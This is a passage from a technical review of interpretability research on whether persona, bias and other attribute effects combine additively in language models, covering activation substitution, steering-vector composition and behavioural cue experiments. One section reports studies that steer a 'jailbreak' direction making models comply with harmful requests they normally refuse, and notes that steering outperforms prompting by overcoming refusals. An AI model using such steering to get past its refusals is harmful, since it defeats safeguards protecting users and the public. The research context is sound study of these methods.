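A score of 1 would mean that removing the interaction has no effect, and a score of 0 would mean that removing it does as much damage as omitting the persona. Xu does not report this comparison. Using a random vector as the baseline instead of the task-only activation could make the additive prediction look worse than it is, because the random vector may do little damage itself. In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024), random substitutions that favoured no direction produced a much smaller average divergence than substitutions built from real activations or their statistics.

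### The marker test

Xu also checked whether the persona persisted in longer answers. For each of the eight occupations, Xu chose marker words from the persona's description, such as "redundancy" for the engineer and "compassion" for the counsellor. The model wrote 80 tokens for each of 24 combinations of persona and review task. Xu made the substitutions at layer 14 of Gemma, at the last prompt token.

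| Condition | Answers with at least one marker | Distinct markers per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Persona prompt, unmodified | 16 of 24 (66.7%) | 1.21 |
| Additive prediction substituted | 14 of 24 (58.3%) | 0.92 |
| Persona contrast subtracted | 15 of 24 (62.5%) | 0.96 |
| No persona in the prompt | 1 of 24 (4.2%) | 0.08 |

The additive prediction preserved most of the markers, but so did subtracting the persona contrast, which should have removed the persona's effect at that site. Xu expected a faithful substitution to match the unmodified answers and subtraction to fall well below them. Subtraction did not, so the test cannot show that the additive prediction transmits the persona, because almost any change at this site might have left the markers in place.

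The measure is also coarse, since an answer that drops from three markers to one still counts as having a marker. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, caution against discrete measures because such measures miss large effects that cross no threshold. Xu's count of distinct markers avoids this problem, but it also barely separates the additive prediction from subtraction.

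### A long interaction with a small effect

Xu's figures show that the raw length of an interaction can be misleading. If the cosine between the mixed contrast and the sum of the single contrasts is c, the interaction must be at least √(1 − c²) times as long as the mixed contrast. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, the median cosine at layer 7 and the last prompt token was 0.862 on the larger grid. The interaction was therefore typically at least half as long as the mixed contrast, yet removing it produced a median divergence of only 0.030.

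The next table applies the same bound to Gemma at layer 14.

| Combinations and position | Median cosine | Interaction, at least | Median KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, last prompt token | 0.874 | 49% | 0.371 |
| 12, first generated token | 0.935 | 35% | 0.049 |
| 12, second generated token | 0.898 | 44% | 0.060 |
| 48, last prompt token | 0.818 | 58% | 0.229 |
| 48, first generated token | 0.875 | 48% | 0.056 |

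In two cases, the interaction was about half as long as the mixed contrast, but the divergence was 0.371 in one and 0.056 in the other. Yan and colleagues' 35% remainder could likewise matter a lot or hardly at all.

Xu suggests that normalisation may be responsible, because the next layer rescales the activation before using it and could remove part of a difference in length. Xu did not test this by intervening on the normalisation step. The interaction may also lie in directions that later layers do not use, or those layers may compensate for its removal by attending to the persona text. Repeating the substitution while blocking that attention would help to separate these explanations.

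The size of the interaction also depends on the baseline persona and task, which are the same in all of Xu's predictions. *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks* (2026) instead uses averages over the full set of prompts to split last-token activations into an overall mean, a term for each variable alone and interaction terms. On Xu's larger grid, this method would predict an activation by adding the persona's average across tasks to the task's average across personas, then subtracting the overall average. The total squared error across the grid would be the smallest possible for an additive prediction. As with averaged concept directions, a fair test would exclude the combination being predicted from the averages.

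A substitution can also mislead because the additive prediction is a vector that no prompt has produced. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant et al., 2025) reports that many kinds of intervention move activations away from their natural distribution, sometimes harmlessly and sometimes not. If the output changes, the network may be responding to an unusual vector rather than to the loss of a useful interaction.

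Unchanged output is not conclusive either. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) modified four language models by planting pathways that none of their test prompts activated, then ran about 1.4 million interventions. Many interventions gave the expected answer only because they had activated a planted pathway. The distance between the altered activation and natural ones did not reliably identify these cases, and two common distance measures did worse than chance on a pronoun task. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions showed the most visible sign of this problem. Liu and Chen found more possible cases in Qwen2.5-7B. Their method can miss a pathway in which every neuron stays within its normal range.

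### Moving the activation without the text

Xu's other main experiment reverses the setting by putting the persona's activation into a prompt that does not describe the persona. The host prompt reads "As a thoughtful person" followed by the task, and the target is the answer to the full persona prompt. The table gives the median divergence from that target over 24 combinations in Gemma.

| Substitution at the last prompt token | Median KL from the target |
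|---|---|
| None | 3.05 |
| True activation from the persona prompt, layer 14 | 2.64 |
| Additive prediction, layer 14 | 2.84 |
| Additive prediction, layers 10, 12 and 14 | 2.81 |
| Additive prediction, nine layers from 6 to 22 | 3.01 |

Even the true activation closed only 13% of the gap, so a poor additive prediction does not explain the failure. Later computation uses more than the activation at the last prompt token. Each layer also stores two vectors, a key and a value, for every earlier token, and attention uses them whenever the model processes a new token. In the host prompt, these vectors represent a thoughtful person. Every token of the answer can attend to them, and so can the last prompt token in the layers above the substitution. Holding the additive prediction in place over more layers did not help, and Xu suggests that it eventually hurts because it prevents the layers from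 updating the activation normally.

The residual stream across all positions contains everything needed to predict the next token. *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* (2026) draws this conclusion from experiments that include replacing one prompt's residual stream with another's in a small model. Xu, by contrast, replaced the stream at only one position.

In the host prompt, the true activation lowered the divergence by only 0.41, and the additive prediction lowered it by 0.21. By this measure, leaving out the interaction loses about half of what the site can transfer. The loss looks much smaller when the additive prediction's divergence of 0.229, the median at layer 14 on the larger grid, is compared with the 3.05 that separates prompts with and without the persona. The host-prompt estimate is rough because it uses medians over a small sample, and KL divergences don't subtract like ordinary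 distances.

Heimersheim and Nanda explain that disturbing an activation in an intact run tests whether it is necessary for the behaviour, while inserting it into a run that lacks the behaviour tests whether it is sufficient. The evidence supports the conclusion that the interaction near the start of the answer is largely unnecessary while the persona text remains in the prompt. This is a narrower claim than Xu's, which is that the additive prediction is causally sufficient there.

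Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, show why the two tests can disagree. Let Y₁₁ be the output when both the chosen component and the rest of the model receive the original input, and Y₀₀ the output when both receive the altered input. Y₁₀ has the original input only in the component, and Y₀₁ only in the rest. Disturbing the component in an intact run measures Y₁₁ − Y₀₁, while restoring it in an altered run measures Y₁₀ − Y₀₀. The two results differ by

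Y₁₁ − Y₁₀ − Y₀₁ + Y₀₀

This has the same form as the interaction between two attributes, but is between one part of the model and the rest. It is zero if the later layers act linearly over the relevant range, and its upper limit grows with the size of both changes. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked attention heads by each measure. The rankings were almost identical when the two inputs differed only in whether a noun was singular or plural, but their correlation fell as low as 0.10 when the inputs were less similar. Replacing a long persona with "a thoughtful person" is a large change, so we should not expect a result from Xu's intact prompts to hold for the host prompts.

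If the persona persists mainly through stored keys and values, transplanting those should work better. In *K/V-Cache Interventions Dissociate Representation Alignment from Persona Expression in Decoder-Only Language Models*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested this on Llama-3.1-8B. They told the model to be a terse emergency nurse, then overwrote its stored keys and values with those from a run in which it played an anxious coding-bootcamp graduate. Replacing them in layers 9 to 20 produced 15.5 markers of the graduate persona per 100 words, while layers 1 to 8 produced almost none. Replacing them in all layers produced 24.8, but the text became repetitive.

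The transplanted material included the graduate's own earlier words, which could have prompted more text in the same style. Sun and colleagues therefore ran a control in which both personas processed identical tokens. Middle-layer replacement still moved a later activation almost as far towards the graduate as before, and the text still contained 10.7 markers per 100 words. But many of the markers are hesitations such as "um" and "oh no", which can also appear in degraded text. The study also covers only one pair of personas and one question. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) reports a preliminary experiment in which editing only the stored keys and values of a model's past replies shifted its current reply.

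Sun and colleagues also found that runs with similar activations at one position can produce very different text. Replacing the stored vectors in the middle layers, the late layers or all layers moved the activation at layer 28 towards the graduate by nearly the same amount, but the share of distinct words in the output was 77%, 39% and 65% respectively.

### Different activations, equal decisions

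Tripathy and Buckmann found the reverse in matched mortgage applications, where changing the applicant's name altered the activations but not the average decision. Each application gave a name, credit score, income, loan amount, loan-to-value ratio and county. The names came from a list of 15 associated with Black Americans and a list of 15 associated with White Americans. The model had to answer "A" to approve or "B" to deny.

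Gemma-3-12B approved 27.27% of the applications with White-associated names and 27.13% of those with Black-associated names. The name changed the decision in 22 of the 1,500 pairs. The model approved only the applicant with the White-associated name in 12 of these pairs, and only the applicant with the Black-associated name in the other 10.

The length of the average difference between the paired activations grew from near zero in the first layer to about 1,200 in the penultimate one. The activations themselves also grew, so the difference was about 1% of their size at both layer 24 and layer 46. In the final layer, the length of the difference dropped to about 8, which Tripathy and Buckmann interpret as a last safeguard against bias. At least part of this drop may come from how the activations were measured, since the software library they used commonly returns the final layer's output after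 normalisation.

A racial difference in the activations can grow while decisions remain equal, because the log-odds of approval depend on the final activation only along one direction, the difference between the unembeddings of "A" and "B". The racial difference can be large in thousands of other directions without affecting this choice on average.

To test whether the difference could influence decisions, Tripathy and Buckmann took 32 approved applicants with White-associated names and added multiples of each layer's average difference to the activations at that layer. At layers 18 to 24, adding 40 times the difference turned almost every approval into a denial. In early and late layers, adding the layer's own difference had little effect. The natural difference is about 1% as long as the activation, so the vector added at 40 times is roughly 40% as long. The experiment shows that the difference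 can affect decisions when greatly amplified, but not that the model is suppressing an effect that would otherwise appear at its natural size.

Tripathy and Buckmann also took the difference vector from layer 46 and added it at layer 24. Adding ten times the vector reversed every approval. They conclude that the late difference is a meaningful signal rather than noise. But the late vector is much longer in raw units and their formula does not rescale it, so its greater effect may come partly from its length. Their placebo vectors, which came from pairs of names from the same racial group, reversed fewer decisions, but they were also shorter. Matching the lengths would show whether the racial direction itself has a special effect.

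The effect was asymmetric. Moving approved White-associated applications towards the Black average produced denials, while moving denied Black-associated applications towards the White average produced few approvals. A non-linear readout could cause this, but so could a linear one if the denied applications started further from the decision threshold. Comparing changes in the log-odds of approval would distinguish these explanations better than counting reversed decisions.

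Tripathy and Buckmann also move approved Black-associated applications towards the White average and count the denials. They expect a symmetric model to produce about as many denials in this test as in the one on approved White-associated applications. With a linear readout, however, opposite vectors have opposite effects, so if one causes denials, the other should make approval more secure.

In Qwen2.5-14B, the intervention worked best on applications with Black-associated names and in later layers. It produced no reliable reversals in Llama-3.1-8B, because at the sensitive layers that model put less than half its probability on the two permitted answers.

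In individual neurons, too, a stronger signal does not necessarily have more influence on the output. Hu, Li and Gao (2026), in *Tracing the Latent Threads*, asked three models to infer patients' race from clinical sentences that mentioned only a language or country. Llama-3.1-8B wrongly classified 395 of 537 White patients as Asian. In these cases, neurons linked to Asian countries and languages were more active than neurons linked to explicit racial terms, but manipulating the racial-term neurons changed the predictions more. Hu and colleagues suggest that other parts of the network compensate when an intervention changes only the indirect signals. Their intervention forced the neurons to strongly negative values, at least five times their usual size, so it too tests the effect of an amplified change.

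These cases show that the size of an internal contrast may not match its effect on the output, but they cannot show whether two attributes add. Suppose one cue moves an internal quantity by 4, another moves it by 2, and the two together move it by 6. If the readout passes on a quarter of every change, the output moves by 1, 0.5 and 1.5. The readout suppresses most of each effect, but the effects still add. The combined effect falls short of the sum only if the amount of suppression depends on what else is present.

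Tripathy and Buckmann's regression allows the effect of race to vary with credit score, and they found no significant racial gap in approval rates or in the log-odds of approval. Race and credit score therefore show no detectable interaction in behaviour, but this is an easy case because race had no average effect. A fuller test would add a second cue, such as the applicant's age, and use cues that each shift the log-odds of approval on their own. Researchers could then measure the interaction between the cues in both the activations and the log-odds, and substitute the additive prediction into the model to see how much of the interaction in the log-odds comes from the interaction in the activations.

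## Steering experiments: adding several directions at once

In a steering experiment, researchers don't wait for a prompt to produce the sum of two effects. They create the sum themselves, by adding two steering vectors to an activation while the model writes. If s_A and s_B are the steering vectors for two attributes, and a and b are the chosen strengths, the activation h becomes

h + a·s_A + b·s_B

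The interaction at that layer is zero by construction. If one attribute's effect on the text shrinks when the other vector is present, the cause must be in the readout. Substituting the additive prediction also imposes an exact sum, but at the cues' natural strength, whereas researchers choose the strength when steering.

The sum stays exact even if the vectors enter at different layers, such as the first at layer 6 and the second at layer 14. For a given text, the second vector cannot affect anything below layer 14, so the activation at layer 14 is the neutral activation, plus the change the first vector has caused by that point, plus the second vector.

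A full test of addition takes four runs: no vector, each vector alone, and both together. Several studies instead compare steering with both vectors to prompting for both attributes, which shows whether steering is useful but not whether the two effects add.

### One merged vector or several injection sites

Early results were discouraging. In *Extending Activation Steering to Broad Skills and Multiple Behaviours* (2024), van der Weij, Poesio and Schoots steered Llama 2 7B Chat on five behaviours: myopia (preferring an immediate reward to a better one later), wealth-seeking, agreeableness, opposition to immigration, and political sycophancy. Each behaviour had about 1,000 two-choice questions, and the score was the share of answers that matched the behaviour.

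They merged the five vectors in eight ways, taking the sum or the mean, with or without tuned strengths, and adding or subtracting the result at layer 15. Only myopia still moved substantially in the intended direction. Every merge removed most of the effect on wealth-seeking, and the immigration score generally moved the wrong way. In some cases the model gave the same answer to nearly every question.

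Injecting the vectors separately, one at each of layers 11 to 15, worked better. The effects on myopia and wealth-seeking were comparable to those of steering each behaviour alone. The effects on agreeableness and immigration were smaller and less stable. Sycophancy did not change, but its vector had almost no effect on its own either.

This comparison does not isolate the effect of the injection site. Averaging five vectors reduces each to a fifth of its strength, so we should expect weak effects even without interference. Summing them keeps each at full strength, but if the five are perpendicular and equally long, the sum is about 2.2 times as long as each one. Van der Weij and colleagues also tried 81 overall strengths for separate injection but only eight preset merges, which gave separate injection more chances to succeed.

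### Composing a language with a behaviour

In *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering*, Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) returned to plain addition and asked whether the earlier failures came from poorly chosen layers and strengths. They steered three attributes: the language of the answer, its conciseness, and "jailbreak", which means complying with harmful requests the model would normally refuse.

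They recorded the residual stream at the last token before the model's answer and computed each vector as a difference of means. For language, they compared 260 English examples with 260 in each of nine other languages. For jailbreak, they compared 260 harmful requests with 260 harmless ones. For conciseness, they compared 540 requests with and without an added instruction such as "Be concise". They scaled every vector to length one, so the steering strength equals the length of the vector they added.

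Next they tested each vector alone at four layers and five strengths. All three attributes responded, but only at certain layers and strengths. Language steering had almost no effect at the latest layer tested, whatever the strength. The table gives the settings they then used when combining the vectors.

| Model | Layer for language | Layer for jailbreak and conciseness | Strengths: language, jailbreak, conciseness |
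|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6 | 14 | 4, 6, 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 16 | 36 | 4, 8, 8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 10 | 22 | 40, 80, 60 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 12 | 28 | 80, 80, 80 |

The strengths for Qwen are about ten times larger because its contrasts are much longer than Llama's.

Each combination was tested on 70 prompts per language. One classifier identified the language of the answer, another rated how unsafe it was, and a language model judged whether it was relevant and coherent. The conciseness score was one minus the ratio of the steered answer's length to a baseline answer's length. The final score was the harmonic mean of the applicable measures, which falls sharply if any measure is low. For example, three measures of 0.9 give a final score of 0.9, but lowering one to 0.3 reduces it to 0.54.

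Kang and colleagues present these scores as graphs without exact values, and compare them with prompts that request the same attributes.

- **Language and jailbreak:** steering beat prompting on average in all four models, by the widest margin in Llama-3.1-70B.
- **Language and conciseness:** steering generally fell below prompting, and results varied more between languages. Llama-3.1-8B did worst and Qwen2.5-14B best.
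- **All three attributes:** steering beat prompting in all four models, with more variation between languages than for either pair.

Refusals may explain this pattern better than how well the vectors combine. A model that has learned to refuse harmful requests will often refuse even when the prompt tells it not to, and Kang and colleagues note that the prompted models refused frequently. Steering outperformed prompting in both combinations that included jailbreak and did worse in the one that did not, where refusals were not an obstacle to prompting.

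A combined score can also fall below a single-attribute score without any interference. Suppose language and relevance each score 0.9, and conciseness scores 0.5 because its vector halves the length of the answer. If these scores stay the same when the vectors are applied together, the pair scores 0.71, compared with 0.9 for language alone.

Some of the successes are modest, too. In one, Llama-3.1-8B had to explain how vaccinations work and what herd immunity is. The steered answer was short and in German, but it was ungrammatical and left out herd immunity.

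The jailbreak and conciseness vectors share a layer in every model, so the three-attribute runs add two vectors at the same layer. These runs still beat prompting, which is some evidence that adding vectors at a single layer can work. Researchers could credit the separate layers for the successes with language only if the same pairs did worse when injected at one layer.

### Does the angle between vectors predict success?

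Kang and colleagues propose that vectors combine well when they are nearly perpendicular. Cosines between the language, jailbreak and conciseness vectors stayed near zero at all depths. The main exception was a slight positive cosine between language and conciseness in late layers, and that pair also performed worse. In Qwen2.5-32B, adding the jailbreak vector to language steering lowered the score only for German and Russian, the two languages whose vectors had the highest late-layer cosine with the jailbreak vector.

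Kang and colleagues treat this as preliminary support. Unrelated vectors are also nearly perpendicular, so cosines near zero do not distinguish vectors that combine well from those that merely have nothing in common. The late-layer cosines also come from layers where no vector was injected. In Llama-3.1-8B, the language vector is injected at layer 6 and the other two at layer 14. The relevant angle is between the jailbreak vector and the change that language steering has caused by layer 14, and that change may differ from the language vector extracted there.

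*Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a theoretical version of the same idea. It proves, under its assumptions, that adding a second vector of ordinary strength is enough to express two traits whose directions are perpendicular. If the directions partly overlap, the second vector can be weaker because the first already produces some of its effect. The effects can still add, but the overlap makes it harder to suppress one trait while keeping the other.

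### Interference or a smaller dose

Oozeer, Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Steering*, developed a non-linear alternative, K-Steering. They train a small neural network to classify activations by attribute, such as the tone of a reply. During generation, they use the network's gradient, which is the direction in which a small change to the activation raises a tone's score fastest. If g₁ and g₂ are the scores of two target tones, one step changes the activation h to

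h + α · ½(∇g₁(h) + ∇g₂(h))

where α is the strength. The formula is still an average of two directions. It differs from ordinary steering because each direction depends on the current activation, whereas a linear classifier would give the same two directions every time. So if a single step of K-Steering beats fixed vectors, this suggests that tailored directions work better than general ones. That would fit Yan and colleagues' finding that contrasts from the same dialogue fit far better than borrowed ones. Only with several steps can moving towards one tone alter the direction for the other.

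Oozeer and colleagues tested a single step on two datasets, ToneBank (six conversational tones) and DebateMix (ten debating styles). The fixed-vector method averages the difference-of-means vectors for the target attributes. They used a separate classifier on the model's last layer to measure the average rise in the target attributes' probabilities. The last column gives the largest possible average rise, which follows from the number of attributes.

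| Dataset and model | Fixed vectors: 1, 2, 3 attributes | K-Steering: 1, 2, 3 attributes | Largest possible rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToneBank, OLMo-2-7B | 0.11, 0.13, 0.04 | 0.37, 0.21, 0.09 | 0.83, 0.33, 0.17 |
| ToneBank, Llama-3.2-3B | 0.12, 0.12, 0.00 | 0.17, 0.17, 0.07 | 0.83, 0.33, 0.17 |
| ToneBank, Mistral-7B | 0.24, 0.12, 0.03 | 0.46, 0.09, 0.07 | 0.83, 0.33, 0.17 |
| DebateMix, OLMo-2-7B | 0.43, 0.24, 0.04 | 0.56, 0.25, 0.09 | 0.90, 0.40, 0.23 |
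| DebateMix, Llama-3.2-3B | 0.02, 0.07, 0.08 | 0.56, 0.25, 0.09 | 0.90, 0.40, 0.23 |

K-Steering did better in every case except Mistral with two tones. The measured effects of both methods drop sharply as the number of attributes grows, and much of the drop occurs because the classifier's probabilities sum to 1, so two target tones can average at most 0.5 and three at most 0.33. As a share of the largest possible rise, the effect of fixed vectors increases from one attribute to two in all five settings. It falls from two to three in four of them, so a third attribute may cause real interference.

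When a language model judged the steered text, the scores also declined little with more attributes. K-Steering averaged 0.35 with one attribute, 0.27 with two and 0.28 with three, and fixed vectors averaged 0.27, 0.24 and 0.27. This is only a rough check, because Oozeer and colleagues gave the judge the combinations on which the two methods differed most.

Even a real decline could come from weaker steering of each attribute rather than from one attribute suppressing another. For each combination, Oozeer and colleagues used the highest strength at which the text stayed coherent. If coherence limits the total length of the added vector, K perpendicular vectors of equal length can each be only 1/√K as long as one added alone, which is 71% for two attributes and 58% for three. Each attribute would then have less effect even if the readout were perfectly additive.

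When they applied each method at every layer to steer towards one debating style and away from another, neither had a clear advantage. Across six pairs of styles, each method did better on two, and the remaining two were ties.

In *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens*, Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues (2026) report a much worse failure. They asked Qwen3-8B for answers that met two or three checkable constraints, such as being in Spanish, in lower case and between 10 and 50 words long. The table gives the share of answers that met every constraint. In "familiar" combinations, both constraints were among those used to train the new method.

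| Method | Two constraints, familiar | Two, new | Three, familiar | Three, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined steering vectors | 1.6% | 0.5% | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| Written instructions | 90.7% | 71.8% | 83.7% | 54.0% |
| Learned tokens, placed side by side | 81.3% | 62.1% | 59.6% | 33.2% |
| Learned tokens with a learned "and" | 90.9% | 76.9% | 83.1% | 59.5% |

Combined steering vectors also produced broken text, with an average quality of 1.1 out of 5. These poor results may come from weak individual vectors rather than from combining them. If two vectors each worked 13% of the time, independently, both would work in only about 1.7% of answers. Radevski and colleagues cite earlier evidence that single steering vectors do far worse than instructions on this kind of constraint.

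The paper's own method replaces each instruction with a trained vector in the prompt, where it acts like an extra word. Placing two of these vectors side by side worked fairly well, but swapping their order changed accuracy by an average of 25 percentage points. A plain sum would be the same in either order. Adding a third vector, trained to represent "and", reduced the difference to 5 points and worked with constraints absent from its training. The model can therefore combine attributes in ways that a sum of vectors does not capture.

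Other methods from 2025 also train extra components to limit interference. *ORBIT* (2026) describes MAT-Steer, which learns how strongly to apply each vector at each token, and MSRS, which separates what attributes share from what is specific to each.

### Arithmetic with persona vectors

Personality traits are a more favourable case for adding directions. In *PERSONA*, Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) extracted vectors for the two poles of each "Big Five" trait, such as outgoing and solitary for extraversion. To get each vector, they prompted a model to express or suppress a trait and took the difference between the average activations of the two sets of answers. They then steered the model with sums and differences of these vectors and scored its behaviour on a personality questionnaire rewritten as scenarios.

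Adding the outgoing and compassionate vectors raised both extraversion and agreeableness. Subtracting the compassionate vector from the outgoing one kept extraversion high and lowered agreeableness. These changes went in the predicted directions, but showing that the effects add also requires their sizes to match those from each vector alone.

Subtracting the solitary vector from the outgoing one raised extraversion more than the outgoing vector alone did. This is weaker evidence of composition because vectors for opposite poles had strongly negative cosine similarities, which makes subtracting the solitary vector much like adding more of the outgoing one.

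Feng and colleagues' single-trait results allow a simpler test. Steering at strength 2 adds the same vector twice, so if effects add in the output, the second unit should raise the score as much as the first. The table uses their trait scores, which a language model assigned on a scale from 0 to 100. The last column gives the two gains in log-odds, with each score converted to a probability (85 becomes 0.85).

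| Trait | Score at strength 0, 1, 2 | Gain from first unit, second unit | Same gains in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solitary | 30.5, 46.3, 62.4 | 15.8, 16.1 | 0.68, 0.65 |
| Outgoing | 45.4, 85.0, 97.7 | 39.6, 12.7 | 1.92, 2.01 |
| Inventive | 63.3, 88.4, 96.1 | 25.1, 7.7 | 1.49, 1.17 |
| Nervous | 13.0, 45.6, 96.8 | 32.6, 51.2 | 1.72, 3.59 |
| Careless | 2.8, 83.8, 96.2 | 81.0, 12.4 | 5.19, 1.59 |

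The outgoing vector looks strongly sub-additive in raw scores but almost exactly additive in log-odds, because the raw score has little room to rise above 85. Switching to log-odds does not make the nervous or careless vectors look additive. The calculation is rough because a judge's ratings aren't probabilities, but it shows that even a vector combined with itself can seem to interfere. Some traits have almost no room to rise. The score for "calm" was 96.1 without steering and 96.6 at strength 1.

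### Adding context and steering in log-odds

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, built a model on the log-odds scale. They combined a steering vector with examples in the prompt, both of which push the language model towards the same persona, such as psychopathy, narcissism or moral nihilism. The prompt contains up to 128 yes-or-no questions about whether the model would make a given statement, each answered as the persona would.

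Their account is Bayesian. The examples act as evidence for the persona, and steering changes how likely the persona was before any evidence. Bayes' rule adds these two contributions in log-odds. If N is the number of examples and m is the steering strength, then

log-odds of the persona's answer = a·m + b + γN^k

Here b is the model's initial leaning, a is the effect of one unit of steering, and γ sets the weight of the examples. The exponent k is below 1, so each new example adds less than the one before. The equation has no term that multiplies m by N, so a unit of steering has the same effect in log-odds however many examples the prompt contains.

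Bigelow and colleagues fitted the four constants to average behaviour in Llama-3.1-8B and predicted the results at steering strengths that they had left out. Across five personas, the predicted and observed probabilities had an average correlation of 0.98. The equation also gives the number of examples at which the persona's answer becomes more likely than not:

N* = (−(a·m + b) / γ)^(1/k)

These predicted crossover points had a correlation of 0.97 with the observed ones.

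The equation predicts abrupt changes because equal steps in log-odds can produce very unequal steps in probability. With invented constants of a = 2, b = −6, γ = 1 and k = ½, the probability of the persona's answer is 0.2% without steering or examples. One unit of steering alone raises it to 1.8%, 16 examples alone raise it to 12%, and both together raise it to 50%. The joint rise is almost four times the sum of the separate rises, although the effects add exactly in log-odds. A second unit of steering, with the same 16 examples, raises the probability to 88%. The crossover, where the probability reaches 50%, falls from 36 examples without steering to 16 with one unit and 4 with two.

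A correlation of 0.98 is impressive for four constants, but it is not a sensitive test of addition. The curves all rise from near 0 to near 1, so a model with a modest interaction could also correlate highly with them. A more informative test would add a term for m multiplied by N^k and check whether the predictions improve. The fit also describes averages over many questions, so interactions on individual questions could cancel out. Both interventions concern one persona, so the result does not show that two different attributes add.

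### Strengths outside the natural range

The equation holds only over a limited range of strengths. Bigelow and colleagues used strengths up to 3 in either direction for the first group of personas and 1.5 for the nihilist ones. Beyond the usual range, more steering no longer reliably strengthens the persona. They suggest the activations have left the region where the model represents the concept linearly. Steering had no clear effect in some other models, including Phi-4-mini.

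Adding two vectors moves the activation out of that region sooner than adding one. Suppose a model's text breaks down when the total change is longer than 10, and each attribute needs a vector of length 8 to show clearly in the output. Each vector works alone, but two perpendicular ones have a combined length of 11.3, so the text breaks down. If the natural contrasts of two cues are only 2 units long, their sum has a length of 2.8, far below the limit, so the failure of the steering vectors would not be evidence of how the cues combine.

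Two vectors may also share content unrelated to either attribute, and their sum would include it twice. *Personality Vector* (2025) reports something similar for vectors added to a model's weights instead of its activations. All of its personality vectors had a large part in common, which seemed to include ordinary conversational style, so subtracting one not only reversed the trait but also made the model answer with disclaimers that an AI has no feelings.

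Successful steering does not show that a model adds attributes when it processes a prompt. In the earlier three-coordinate model, the race and age contrasts sum to (1, 1, 0), but the prompt with both cues gives (1, 1, 5). Injecting the sum might well produce text that reflects both attributes anyway. Injection bypasses the earlier layers that combine the cues, so its success is evidence only about what the later layers can do with a sum.

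## Behavioural experiments: how the effects of several cues combine in the output

Steering experiments add vectors to a model's activations. Researchers can also vary several cues in the prompt, without intervening on the activations, and check whether the answer changes by the sum of the cues' separate effects. Yan and colleagues did this with film requests and found that two cues together shifted the recommendations 28% to 38% less than that sum. Other experiments cover more models, cues and questions, and measure answers in log-odds, prices, questionnaire scores or shares of survey responses.

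### Many weak cues, measured in log-odds

The broadest evidence for addition comes from Boix-Adsera and Tessler (2026), in *Model Hypnosis*. They tested 16 open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, putting irrelevant text before questions that had two permitted answers. The text was a list of animals, a block of technical metadata, a short story in varying paraphrases, or the same story with varying typos. The questions were about which of two numbers the model preferred, a moral judgment, or whether the model was conscious. The four kinds of text and three questions make 12 settings.

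Each text has between 10 and 20 slots, such as the positions in the list of animals. For each model and setting, Boix-Adsera and Tessler filled the slots at random to make 12,000 prompts and read the log-odds of the two answers from the model's token scores. They then fitted

log-odds = β₀ + β₁(s₁) + β₂(s₂) + … + β_L(s_L)

where s₁ is the text in the first slot, β₁(s₁) is its effect there, and L is the number of slots. No term depends on two slots at once. On prompts left out of the fit, the equation explained a median of about 75% of the variance in log-odds. The figure was between 54% and 93% for the middle nine-tenths of the combinations of model and setting.

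Part of the quarter that the equation leaves unexplained comes from estimation error in the fitted effects, not from interaction. The error is especially large for the animal lists, where the equation has 2,000 effects to estimate (200 animals in 10 positions). The token scores contain no sampling noise.

Boix-Adsera and Tessler measured interactions more directly by allowing only two animals in each of 10 slots and running all 1,024 possible lists. Having every list let them divide the variance exactly among single swaps, pairs of swaps and larger groups. In Qwen2.5-7B, single swaps accounted for 87.3% of the variance and pairs for another 9.5%, averaged over 16 choices of animals. In Llama-3.1-8B, single swaps and pairs together accounted for 95.2%. The pattern was similar for longer lists and paraphrased sentences.

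These shares understate the interaction in any particular pair, because variance squares each effect. In Qwen, each of the 10 swaps accounts for about 8.7% of the variance on average, and each of the 45 pairs for about 0.2%. In log-odds, the four-prompt interaction for a typical pair is still about 30% as large as the effect of a typical swap. A share of variance also has no sign, so it cannot show whether the pairs are sub-additive or super-additive.

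The effects of the animals also roughly add to those of the surrounding text. When Boix-Adsera and Tessler reworded the sentence around the list in 15 ways, the overall log-odds shifted, but the slope relating the list's summed scores to the log-odds stayed nearly the same. They do not explain why the effects add, though they chose weak cues, which favours addition.

### Sales claims, measured in log-odds and in price

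In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) studied cues meant to persuade. They added a sentence, such as a claim that the product is a best-seller, to the description of one of two closely matched products and asked GPT-4o to recommend one. They then raised the price of the product with the added sentence until GPT-4o chose it only half the time. The premium at that point is the cue's price-equivalent, which was about 13% for a strong best-seller claim on headphones.

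Price-equivalents can distinguish cues that look equally strong in choice rates. When prices were equal, each of six kinds of added sentence led the model to choose the product at least 95% of the time, but their price-equivalents ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%. Choice rates are also a poor scale for testing addition, because they can't exceed 100%. If two cues each raise a product's share from 50% to 95%, adding their effects would give a share of 140%.

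To test how cues combine, Buecheler and colleagues chose three that were not strong enough to win every time: a claim of popularity, an expert endorsement and a claim of scarcity. Each was either present or absent, giving eight versions. A neutral sentence replaced each absent cue so that every description had the same number of sentences, because adding even a neutral sentence made a description win nearly every choice against one without it. Without the filler, each cue's measured effect would include the advantage of an extra sentence, and the additive prediction would count that advantage once per cue.

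There was no significant interaction between any two cues, or among all three, in either log-odds or price. The two scales should agree if a rising price lowers the log-odds at a constant rate. Suppose two cues raise the log-odds by a and b separately and by a + b together, and each percentage point of premium lowers them by c. The price-equivalents are then a/c and b/c separately and (a + b)/c together, so the effects also add in price.

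The experiment covered six product pairs, one model and one cue of each type. Buecheler and colleagues note that their intervals still allow moderate interactions. The result is therefore consistent with addition but does not rule out a shortfall as large as the one Yan and colleagues found.

### When exceeding both parts is only addition

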